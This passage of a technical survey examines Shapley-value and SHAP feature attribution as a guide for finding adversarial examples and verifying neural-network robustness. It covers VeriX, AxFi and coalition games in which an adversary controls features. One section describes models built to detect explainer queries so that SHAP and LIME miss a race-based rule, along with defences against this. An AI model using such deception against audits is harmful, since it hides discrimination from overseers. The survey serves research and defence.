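| No one | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One other feature | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two other features | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

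The average change is 11/64, or 0.172. Features 2, 3 and 4 each score −0.120, although changing any one of them flips the decision.

The score for feature 1 does describe something a defender might want to know. When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 0 and no attack can succeed, so its current value makes this input vulnerable. But an attacker has no reason to change feature 1, and a search that started with the highest absolute score would first make the one change that rules out success.

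Shapley values can also assign zero to a relevant feature. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, the first paper in the series, uses a function that outputs feature 2 if feature 1 is 1, and feature 3 if feature 1 is 0. At $(1,1,1)$ the abductive explanations are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, so all three features are relevant. Their Shapley values are 0, 3/8 and 1/8, respectively. Feature 1 gets zero because it raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 when it is added to feature 2 and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 when it is added to feature 3, and these contributions cancel.

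An attacker can flip this decision by changing feature 2 alone, or features 1 and 3 together. A search for the attack with the fewest changes can therefore ignore feature 1. But if a defender protects feature 2, the only remaining attack involves changing feature 1.

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the Shapley value counts coalitions that it should not. Every coalition is acceptable in Shapley's original setting, but in their view some sets of features have no place in an explanation. As the table shows, adding a feature to a coalition that already forces the decision cannot change the average, so an irrelevant feature gets its whole score from coalitions that leave the decision open. Their argument does not yet give a remedy, because relevant features also get their scores from those coalitions, and excluding all such coalitions would reduce every score to zero.

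### How often relevance and the scores disagree

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no function of four features except the two constant ones. Each of these 65,534 functions has 16 inputs, which makes 1,048,544 cases. The last column below divides the number of problems they counted by the number of cases. This gives an upper limit on the share of cases with each type of problem, because one case might contain several problems of the same type.

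| Problem | Functions with at least one instance | Share of cases, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The middle column overstates how common the problems are for a typical input, because it counts a function if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. Non-zero scores for irrelevant features are common by either measure, but they do little harm to a search if they are small. Wrong rankings matter more, and they affect at most a tenth of the cases. The decision tree above belongs to the rarest group.

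*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with these problems exist for every number of features above two or three, depending on the problem. The problems are therefore not limited to small functions, but the proof does not show how common they are among large ones.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* examines classifiers from other people's work. In a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%). In a textbook tree for judging whether a fruit is ripe, this happened for 82 of 486 inputs (16.9%). In five decision diagrams built from public datasets, it happened for between 11.5% and 33.3% of the inputs tested.

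One record from the meningitis tree has two abductive explanations, age with vomiting and age with the zone where the patient lives. Petechiae, small spots on the skin, are irrelevant but score −0.143, about three times the size of the scores for vomiting and zone, which are both 0.045. Age has the highest score, 0.357, and is in both explanations, so changing it alone can flip the diagnosis. A search that followed the ranking would therefore try age first, even though petechiae are wrongly ranked above vomiting and zone.

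All these figures are for exact Shapley values, and estimates add further errors. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* compared the standard SHAP software with exact values on six datasets, and the software put every pair of features in the right order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

### Objections to the counterexamples

The most natural objection is that Shapley values and relevance answer different questions, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they cannot see what useful meaning a score could have if it is zero for the feature that settles the decision and largest for one that never affects it. They also point to early claims for the method, such as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

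The objection is correct about what the scores measure. They divide the difference between the actual output and the average output among the features, and in the four-feature tree, feature 1 does affect that difference. But this doesn't help someone directing a verifier, who needs to know which features are relevant.

Another objection is that the examples are artificial. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and that the published trees and diagrams show the same problems. The first point is a good argument against the claim that Shapley values always rank features correctly, but a weaker one against using them to order a search, where a method that is wrong on a fifth of inputs may still save time overall. None of these tests measured search time. The trees and diagrams also had at most nine features, each with a few possible values,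 so they were far simpler than an image classifier.

Critics could also blame these problems on how absent features are filled in. Huang and Marques-Silva say their initial experiments with baselines found problems in a far higher percentage of functions, but they leave the details to later work.

### Keeping the Shapley value and changing the payoff

If Shapley values do not respect relevance, one could instead compute feature scores directly from abductive explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) does this with indices that political scientists use to measure voting power. One of them, the Deegan-Packel index, gives each explanation an equal share of the credit and splits that share equally among its features. In the function with explanations $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, features 1, 2 and 3 score 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The paper rules out the Shapley value because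 it also depends on the payoffs of non-minimal coalitions, but leaves open whether it could be used with a looser definition of explanation.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, take up that possibility. They now blame only the value function and keep Shapley's formula. One of their tools is a similarity test, which returns 1 if the class matches that of the original input and 0 otherwise. For a model with numerical outputs, it returns 1 if the output has changed by no more than a chosen amount.

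An example in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) shows why this helps. A model with two yes-or-no features outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs $1+2\alpha$ if feature 2 is 1 and $1-6\alpha$ if feature 2 is 0. At $(1,1)$, feature 1 alone forces the output. If the payoff is the average output, the Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and $\alpha$ for feature 2, and $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large. If the payoff is the probability that the output is still 1, the Shapley values are 1/2 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

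For a yes-or-no classifier, this change can affect only the signs of the Shapley values, because the average output is already the probability of one of the two classes. The four-feature tree needs a stricter payoff, such as 1 for a coalition that forces the decision and 0 for any other. Measures of voting power score winning and losing coalitions this way, and Marques-Silva and colleagues cite them as the precedent that SHAP did not follow.

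With the stricter payoff, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Any coalition that forces the decision contains an abductive explanation, and an irrelevant feature is never part of one. Removing an irrelevant feature from the coalition therefore leaves the payoff at 1, so the feature contributes nothing. A relevant feature contributes 1 when it joins the other features of an explanation that includes it, and no contribution is negative, so its score is positive. In the four-feature tree, the scores become 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The function with explanations $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ gives the glove game, with feature 2 as the left glove, and the scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

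These Shapley values take a lot of computation. Finding one payoff requires proving that the class cannot change while some features stay fixed and the rest vary, which is itself a verification problem. A verifier would have to solve many such problems before it could use the values to decide how to approach the original one.

No algorithm is likely to compute these scores quickly in every case. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* points out that any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features also reveals which features are relevant. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete even for a family of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. Marques-Silva and colleagues nevertheless outline a method for estimating their new scores, describe it as efficient in practice, and report preliminary experiments.

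The stricter payoff has the same limitation as relevance. Absent features can take any value, so $x_3$ in the small network still scores zero, although it is part of the nearest adversarial example in $L_\infty$ distance. A payoff for verification would have to consider only inputs within the distance limit, which would make it close to a payoff that credits features for an adversary's success.

By January 2025 the critics argued that existing SHAP scores are unfit for uses that demand rigour, but that Shapley values with a different payoff are suitable. Practitioners had not adopted this change by 2026, when VeriSHAP still used the average output as its payoff. For verification, the choice of payoff affects only the speed of the search, provided that the proof lets every feature vary.

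### What the scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim published a more general negative result in 2024, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to any method, such as SHAP, whose scores are additive across models and sum to the difference between the output and its baseline or average. No test based only on these scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the input, for example whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. This holds when the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of moderate size.

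In the small network, for example, the Shapley values with an all-zero baseline depend on the output at only eight inputs. Adding a few neurons could lower the output below 0.75 in a small region around $(0.95,1,1)$ without changing it at any of those eight inputs. All three Shapley values would remain 0.5, but the safe radius would fall from 0.3 to at most 0.05.

The dent does not undermine a proof of robustness, because such a proof uses information that the scores lack. The output must change at a rate of at least 15 per unit to drop from 1.5 to below 0.75 within a distance of 0.05. The original network's Lipschitz constant for $L_\infty$ is 2.5, so a verifier that has proved this constant can rule out the dent.

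The theorem affects the search because it rules out any general guarantee that a SHAP ranking will beat a random one at finding features to exploit. This is a worst-case result, so a ranking may still help on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly with repeated queries, which is how DeepGame's sensitivity score works.

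### Models built to hide a feature

The classifiers so far mislead by accident or as demonstrations, but the one that Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues describe in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) is designed to mislead. They trained a detector to recognise the artificial inputs, so that the model could apply a harmless rule to those and a discriminatory one, such as deciding by race alone, to real inputs. They tried this on data about criminal defendants, local communities and loan applicants.

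How well race stays hidden depends on whether the two rules agree about the person. Suppose the detector recognises every mixture and both rules give the baseline a 0. If both rules give this person a 1, each coalition has the payoff that the harmless rule alone would produce, so race scores zero. If only the discriminatory rule gives a 1, and the harmless one gives 0 to every mixture, only the full coalition has a nonzero payoff, so each of the $n$ features, including race, scores $1/n$. Because the scores must add up to the real output, they differ from those of the harmless rule alone whenever the two rules disagree.

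One defence is to keep artificial inputs out of the calculation. Conditional Shapley values do this in principle, but the protection depends on how accurately the data's distribution is estimated. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer, 2023) instead uses anomaly detection to recognise models that handle an explainer's queries differently from real inputs, and to defend the explanation against them.

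A verifier does not need either defence for its proof, because it works from the network's weights and covers every input in a region around a real record, including those where the discriminatory rule applies. Hiding a feature at the bottom of the ranking only slows the search. But if the verifier saves time by holding low-scoring features fixed, the builder could obtain a valid proof that the decision is stable under changes to every feature except the one that determines it.

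## Scoring features by what an adversary who controls them can do

A coalition's payoff can also be the answer to a verification question, namely whether an adversary who controls only the coalition's features can change the predicted class by altering them a limited amount. The payoff is 1 if the adversary can and 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value then measures how much controlling that feature helps the adversary, which is closer to what a verifier needs than the feature's share of the network's output.

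### Who controls the system

*Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) uses a payoff of this kind to explain how hardware and software behave. It models a system as a set of states, each with one or more possible next states. Two players, Sat and Unsat, divide the states between them, and whoever controls a state chooses the next one. Sat wins if the system meets its specification, and Unsat wins if it doesn't. A set of states has a payoff of 1 if Sat can guarantee a win by controlling exactly those states, and 0 otherwise. The importance of a state is its Shapley value in this coalition game.

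One example is a system that keeps testing a server. It meets its specification if it runs infinitely many tests and gets only finitely many wrong answers. Sat needs to control both the server and the idle state, where the system could wait forever instead of testing, so each has an importance of 1/2. Adding a backup server lets the system choose which server to test. Sat now needs the idle state and any two of the first server, the backup and the state that chooses between them. The idle state still has an importance of 1/2, but the other three have 1/6 each. An older measure, the degree of responsibility, depends only on the smallest group in which a state makes the difference, and it gives each of the four states 1/3.

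For a simple specification, such as reaching a goal state, a computer can find the winner for any one division of the states in polynomial time. Importance is harder to compute because it depends on every possible division. Deciding whether a state has any importance is NP-complete, and computing its exact importance is #P-complete. Linear temporal logic is a standard language for requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". For specifications written in it, even deciding whether a state has any importance can take doubly exponential time, which Mascle and colleagues say almost rules out practical use.

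Importance is forward-looking, in the terms of *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), because it covers everything a system might do. A backward-looking measure starts from a failure that has already happened, which suits debugging. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) defines both kinds for safety properties, which require that a system never reach a bad state. In its forward-looking example, three people control the track switches outside a train station and must keep a train away from a closed platform. Alice can guarantee this alone, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. Alice's responsibility is 2/3, and Bob's and Charlie's are 1/6 each.

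### Giving an adversary some of the features

For a classifier, the players are the input features and $e$ is the adversary's budget. A coalition $S$ wins if some input $x'$ satisfies

$$x'_{\bar S}=x_{\bar S},\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le e,\qquad \text{class}(x')\neq\text{class}(x).$$

This scoring method applies the 2021 definition and is not an established method for neural networks. Unlike DeepGame, it has no turns, because the adversary controls the whole coalition at once. In each order of arrival, at most one feature turns a losing coalition into a winning one. This pivotal feature gets all the credit for that order, so a feature's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. Political scientists call this value the Shapley-Shubik index in games where each coalition either wins or loses.

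Létoffé and colleagues define a constrained adversarial example almost the same way, as one that lies within a distance limit and leaves a chosen set of features unchanged. They state that one exists exactly when the remaining features form a weak contrastive explanation, meaning they can change the class while the others stay fixed. But their definition of a weak contrastive explanation sets no distance limit, so the two conditions are equivalent only if the adversarial example's limit is too loose to matter. For instance, features 1 and 2 in the small network can change the class together, but not with a budget of 0.35.

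The budget that each coalition needs in the small network at $(1,1,1)$ follows from the formula for its output.

| Features the adversary controls | Output after lowering them by $e$ | Wins if $e$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | $1.5-2.5e$ | 0.3 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | $1.5-2e$ | 0.375 |
| $x_1,x_3$ or $x_2,x_3$ | $1.5-1.5e$ | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone | $1.5-e$ | 0.75 |
| $x_3$ alone | $1.5-0.5e$ | Never |

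(The first two formulas hold for budgets up to 0.5, where the ReLU reaches zero, and both coalitions win before that point.) These limits give the following scores.

| Budget | Smallest winning coalitions | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | All three features | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Any two features | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
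| 0.8 | $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The third feature's score rises and falls as the budget grows. With a budget of 0.35 the adversary needs every feature, and with 0.4 the first two are enough. At 0.6 the third feature becomes useful again because it can replace either of the others, and at 0.8 it no longer helps. A feature's score at one budget is therefore a poor guide to its score at another, even a slightly larger one.

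The scores also don't show how many features a defender must protect. They are the same for budgets of 0.4 and 0.8, but at 0.4 protecting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ stops every attack, while at 0.8 the defender must protect both. The smallest winning coalitions show this difference, so they are worth reporting along with the scores.

With a budget of 1, each feature can take any value, and the scores match those for the stricter payoff that credits a coalition for forcing the decision. The two payoffs always give the same scores if they use the same distance limit. Suppose the adversary gains control of the features one at a time, and feature $i$ is the one that makes an attack possible. If a defender fixes the features in the reverse order, the adversary can still attack until $i$ is fixed, but not afterward. So $i$ is pivotal for the defender too, and averaging over all orders gives the same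 scores. Mascle and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for their game, that negating a specification leaves every importance unchanged.

### How far the attack has to go

A payoff of 0 or 1 does not reflect how much the adversary had to change. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) instead uses the $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ size of the perturbation as the payoff. It divides an image into a grid of regions and runs an attack that can change only the regions in a coalition. A region's Shapley value measures how much it reduces the perturbation size. No attack is possible if every pixel is fixed, so for the empty coalition the attack perturbs extra regions that are not players.

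These costs are closely related to the scores for a fixed budget. Let $r(S)$ be the smallest distance at which coalition $S$ can change the class, or $d$ if it cannot do so within a limit $d$. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging the win-or-lose scores over all budgets from 0 to $d$ gives the Shapley values for the payoff

$$\frac{d-r(S)}{d}.$$

For the small network with $d=1$, the averages are about 0.296, 0.296 and 0.108. They add up to 0.7, which is 1 minus the safe radius of 0.3. Averaging removes the need to pick a budget, and it gives the third feature a small score instead of one that switches between zero and a third.

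An attack gives only an upper bound on $r(S)$. Because the scores depend on differences between these distances, they could be too high or too low. Guaranteed scores would also need a lower bound for each coalition, which a verifier could provide.

The same distances can also be used without dividing credit among features. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) looks for the best set of at most $K$ features and defines "best" in two ways. In the cooperative version, it is the set in which an adversary needs the smallest change to alter the class. In the adversarial version, it is the set that, when held fixed, maximizes the change an adversary must make to the other features. If $K$ is 1, both versions choose $x_1$ or $x_2$ in the small network. Checking every set takes too long for realistic inputs, so the paper uses a greedy algorithm.

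*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) describes a related test for rankings. The adversary first controls the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on. With a good ranking, the distance needed for a successful attack falls quickly. If the ranking is $x_1,x_2,x_3$, the distances in the small network are 0.75, 0.375 and 0.3. If $x_3$ comes first, the first attack is impossible, and the next two distances are 0.5 and 0.3. Applying this test to SHAP rankings would directly measure how useful they are for finding adversarial examples.

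### Explanations computed with a verifier

The tool VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) already runs the queries this game requires on neural networks. It looks for an abductive explanation with a distance limit, which is a set of features whose values guarantee the network's output as long as every other feature changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

VeriX goes through the features one at a time, starting with an adversary who controls none of them. For each feature, it uses the verifier Marabou to check whether the adversary could change the network's answer by controlling this feature as well as those already granted. If not, the adversary gets the feature. If so, the feature joins the explanation and stays fixed, and Marabou returns an input that changes the network's answer, which shows why the feature has to be there.

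The first feature to join the explanation is the pivotal feature for that order. VeriX then checks the remaining features, whereas the Shapley value uses only the pivotal feature of each order and averages over many orders, which removes the arbitrary choice of a single order. With a budget of 0.4 in the small network, VeriX returns $x_2$ if it checks the features in the order 3, 1, 2, but $x_1$ if it checks them in the order 3, 2, 1. Both explanations are correct, and the Shapley values treat the two features equally.

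The order also affects the size of the explanation. VeriX normally starts with the pixels that change the network's confidence least when replaced one at a time. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon$ at 5%, explanations averaged 181 pixels in this order and 294 in random orders. Each explanation took about 175 seconds to compute. Anchors, an earlier method without formal guarantees, took 13 seconds. But only 37 of its 100 explanations for digits passed a test in which Wu, Wu and Barrett overlaid each one on 1,000 other images.

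$\varepsilon$ matters as much here as the budget does in the game. For one handwritten 0, the explanation shrank as $\varepsilon$ fell. At 1% it was empty, because the adversary could not change the answer even when it controlled every pixel.

### What the scores would cost

Controlling more features never hurts an adversary, who can always leave the extra ones alone. If features are added one at a time, in any order, the adversary therefore loses up to some point and wins from then on. A binary search can find the pivotal feature, the one that turns the loss into a win. With 64 features, an initial call checks that controlling all of them lets the adversary change the class. If it does, the next call tests whether the first 32 are enough. If they are, the pivotal feature is among them, and otherwise it is in the second half. Repeating this halving finds the feature in six calls after the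 initial check.

A sample of 1,000 orders then takes about 6,000 calls. If a feature is pivotal in a share $\phi$ of all orders, the standard error of its estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\phi(1-\phi)}{1000}},$$

which is at most 0.016. That is accurate enough to identify a few dominant features, but not to rank 64 features that each score about 1/64. The time depends on the calls. VeriX's average on digits works out at about 0.22 seconds per pixel, and at that speed 6,000 calls take 22 minutes. If every call ran until VeriX's limit of 300 seconds, they would take three weeks. Calls near the pivotal feature are likely to be the slowest, since the adversary there can only just win or only just fails.

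Reusing results can reduce the number of calls, because every coalition that contains a winning coalition also wins, and every coalition inside a losing one also loses.

Timeouts are a more serious problem, because they leave some coalitions without a verdict. Suppose that in one order the verifier proves that no adversarial example exists when the adversary controls the first 20 features, finds one when the adversary controls the first 25, and times out on the sets in between. The pivotal feature could then be any of features 21 to 25. Counting the orders in which a feature is certainly pivotal gives a lower bound on its estimate, and counting those in which it could be pivotal gives an upper bound. These bounds don't account for sampling error, which adds further uncertainty.

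Treating a timeout as a defeat for the adversary can produce false scores. With a budget of 0.4 in the small network, suppose the verifier times out only on the coalition of $x_1$ and $x_2$. If that counts as a defeat, each feature scores 1/3, although $x_3$ should score 0. Allowing for either outcome gives a range of 1/3 to 1/2 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0 to 1/3 for $x_3$, which includes the correct values. When the verifier can't decide, VeriX adds the feature being tested to the explanation, which keeps the guarantee valid but makes the explanation larger. When Wu, Wu and Barrett replaced Marabou with a faster verifier that often can't decide, the average explanation for digits grew from 181 pixels to 331.

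If the verifier proves that the network is robust within the budget, the full coalition loses and every score is zero, because the scores must add up to that coalition's payoff. The zeros mean only that this adversary can't exploit any of the features, which may still differ in influence. Ranking them would require a larger budget.

The scores can only speed up a proof so much, because the first step in computing them is to let the adversary control every feature, which is the original verification question. A feature that scores exactly zero makes no difference to any coalition, so holding it fixed can't change the verdict for that budget, which SHAP scores don't guarantee. But the scores are more useful after a verifier has found an adversarial example, when a designer wants to know which sensors or inputs to protect. Averaged over a dataset, the scores add up to the share of inputs that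 an adversary can get misclassified within the budget, so they divide the network's overall vulnerability among its features.

A backward-looking version, in the spirit of Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, would start from a single adversarial example and restore the features in a coalition to their original values. The coalition's payoff would be 1 if the original class returns and 0 otherwise. This would take much less computation, since each payoff needs only one run of the network, but the scores depend on the example. In the small network, $(0.65,0.65,0.65)$ and $(0.6,0.6,0.6)$ are both adversarial examples within a budget of 0.4. In the first, restoring any one feature brings back the original class, so each feature scores 1/3. In the second, restoring $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone brings it back but restoring $x_3$ alone doesn't, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ score 1/2 each and $x_3$ scores 0.

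### Counting the adversarial examples a feature rules out

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, argue that payoffs of 0 and 1 are too coarse. Two coalitions of fixed features may both fail to force the decision, even though one rules out far more adversarial examples. Their AxFi scores account for this difference.

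AxFi starts from the minimal attacks, the smallest sets of features that can change the class. Let there be $k$ of them, $Y_1,\dots,Y_k$, and let $w_i$ be the number of adversarial examples that change exactly the features in $Y_i$. Fixing any feature in $Y_i$ rules out all $w_i$ of these examples, and a coalition earns $w_i/k$ for each attack it blocks in this way. The features in an attack are interchangeable, so they share its credit equally, and the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

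$$\phi_j=\frac1k\sum_{i:\,j\in Y_i}\frac{w_i}{|Y_i|}.$$

In one example from Huang and colleagues, any two of three features can change the class but no single feature can, so the win-or-lose payoff gives each feature 1/3. Changing features 1 and 2 produces one adversarial example, changing 1 and 3 produces four, and changing 2 and 3 produces two. The AxFi scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 5/6, 1/2 and 1, so feature 3 is the best one to protect. Huang and colleagues also offer a version based on the Banzhaf index, which gives every coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. The two versions agree here because each attack involves two features.

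The number of adversarial examples measures exposure to random errors better than exposure to an adversary, who needs only one. Counting them can also be difficult. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues estimated the proportion of adversarial examples for each attack from 5,000 random inputs, which could miss rare ones. Their distance measure counts changed features without limiting how far each one moves, although they suggest restricting the calculation to nearby inputs as an extension.

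The tests of AxFi covered decision trees, boosted trees (models that add up many small trees) and logistic regression, but not neural networks. AxFi took less than a hundredth of a second per input for single decision trees. For boosted trees on a vehicle dataset, it took 493 seconds, compared with about 0.001 seconds for SHAP. AxFi took longer because it is hard to find all the minimal attacks, whose number can grow exponentially.

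If every attack has the same weight, AxFi becomes the Deegan-Packel index applied to minimal attacks instead of abductive explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* tests the Deegan-Packel, Holler-Packel and Responsibility indices on classifiers built to hide their bias from SHAP and LIME. The Holler-Packel index depends on how many explanations contain a feature, and the Responsibility index depends on the size of the smallest such explanation. In one experiment, all three indices ranked race first for at least 86% of the test records, while SHAP did so for 41.6%. This kind of deception is less effective against abductive explanations because they depend on the model's decisions rather than on an average over artificial inputs.

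### Other Shapley studies of robustness

*Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning* (Pelegrina and Siraj, 2022) uses "robustness" in a different sense, to mean a classifier's performance across decision thresholds. A bank, for example, can approve a loan when the predicted chance of repayment is above 50% or above 80%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises how well a classifier separates the two classes over all such thresholds. It is 1 if every positive case scores higher than every negative case, and 0.5 for random guessing.

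Their payoff is the AUC of a model retrained on only the coalition's features, minus 0.5. If the full model has an AUC of 0.95, the features' scores sum to 0.45. These scores can help in choosing features, and a feature with a negative score lowers performance. But they do not measure resistance to an adversary. Suppose one feature separates the classes perfectly, with a gap of only 0.01 between them, and the other features carry no information. That feature gets the full score of 0.5, yet changing it by just over 0.01 could cause an error.

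Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, do study adversarial examples, but their payoff is the log-probability of a class when the network sees only some of the pixels. They measure how pairs of pixels interact. For pixels $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other visible pixels, the interaction is

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

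An interaction's order is the number of pixels in $S$. Ren and colleagues found that attacks mainly disrupted high-order interactions, which depend on large parts of the image. In networks trained on adversarial examples, high-order interactions were more stable, and low-order interactions were more specific to a single class. They attribute the stability to these more specific low-order interactions, since large patterns are built from small ones.

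Features that an adversary has to change together may not interact in the network's output. In the small network, with an all-zero baseline and the output as the payoff, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have an interaction of 1, while $x_3$ has none with either of them. An adversary with a budget of 0.35 still has to change all three, because changing only some of them does not move the output across the decision threshold.

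Related papers use Shapley-based interactions to study transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) examines interactions within the perturbation, and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) uses them to explain why various existing methods increase transferability. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) treats frequency bands of an image, from broad shapes to fine detail, as the players. The payoff is the average log-likelihood of the network's predictions when images contain only the bands in a coalition. The scores measure how much the network relies on easily disturbed bands, but not whether an adversary confined to one of those bands could change the class.
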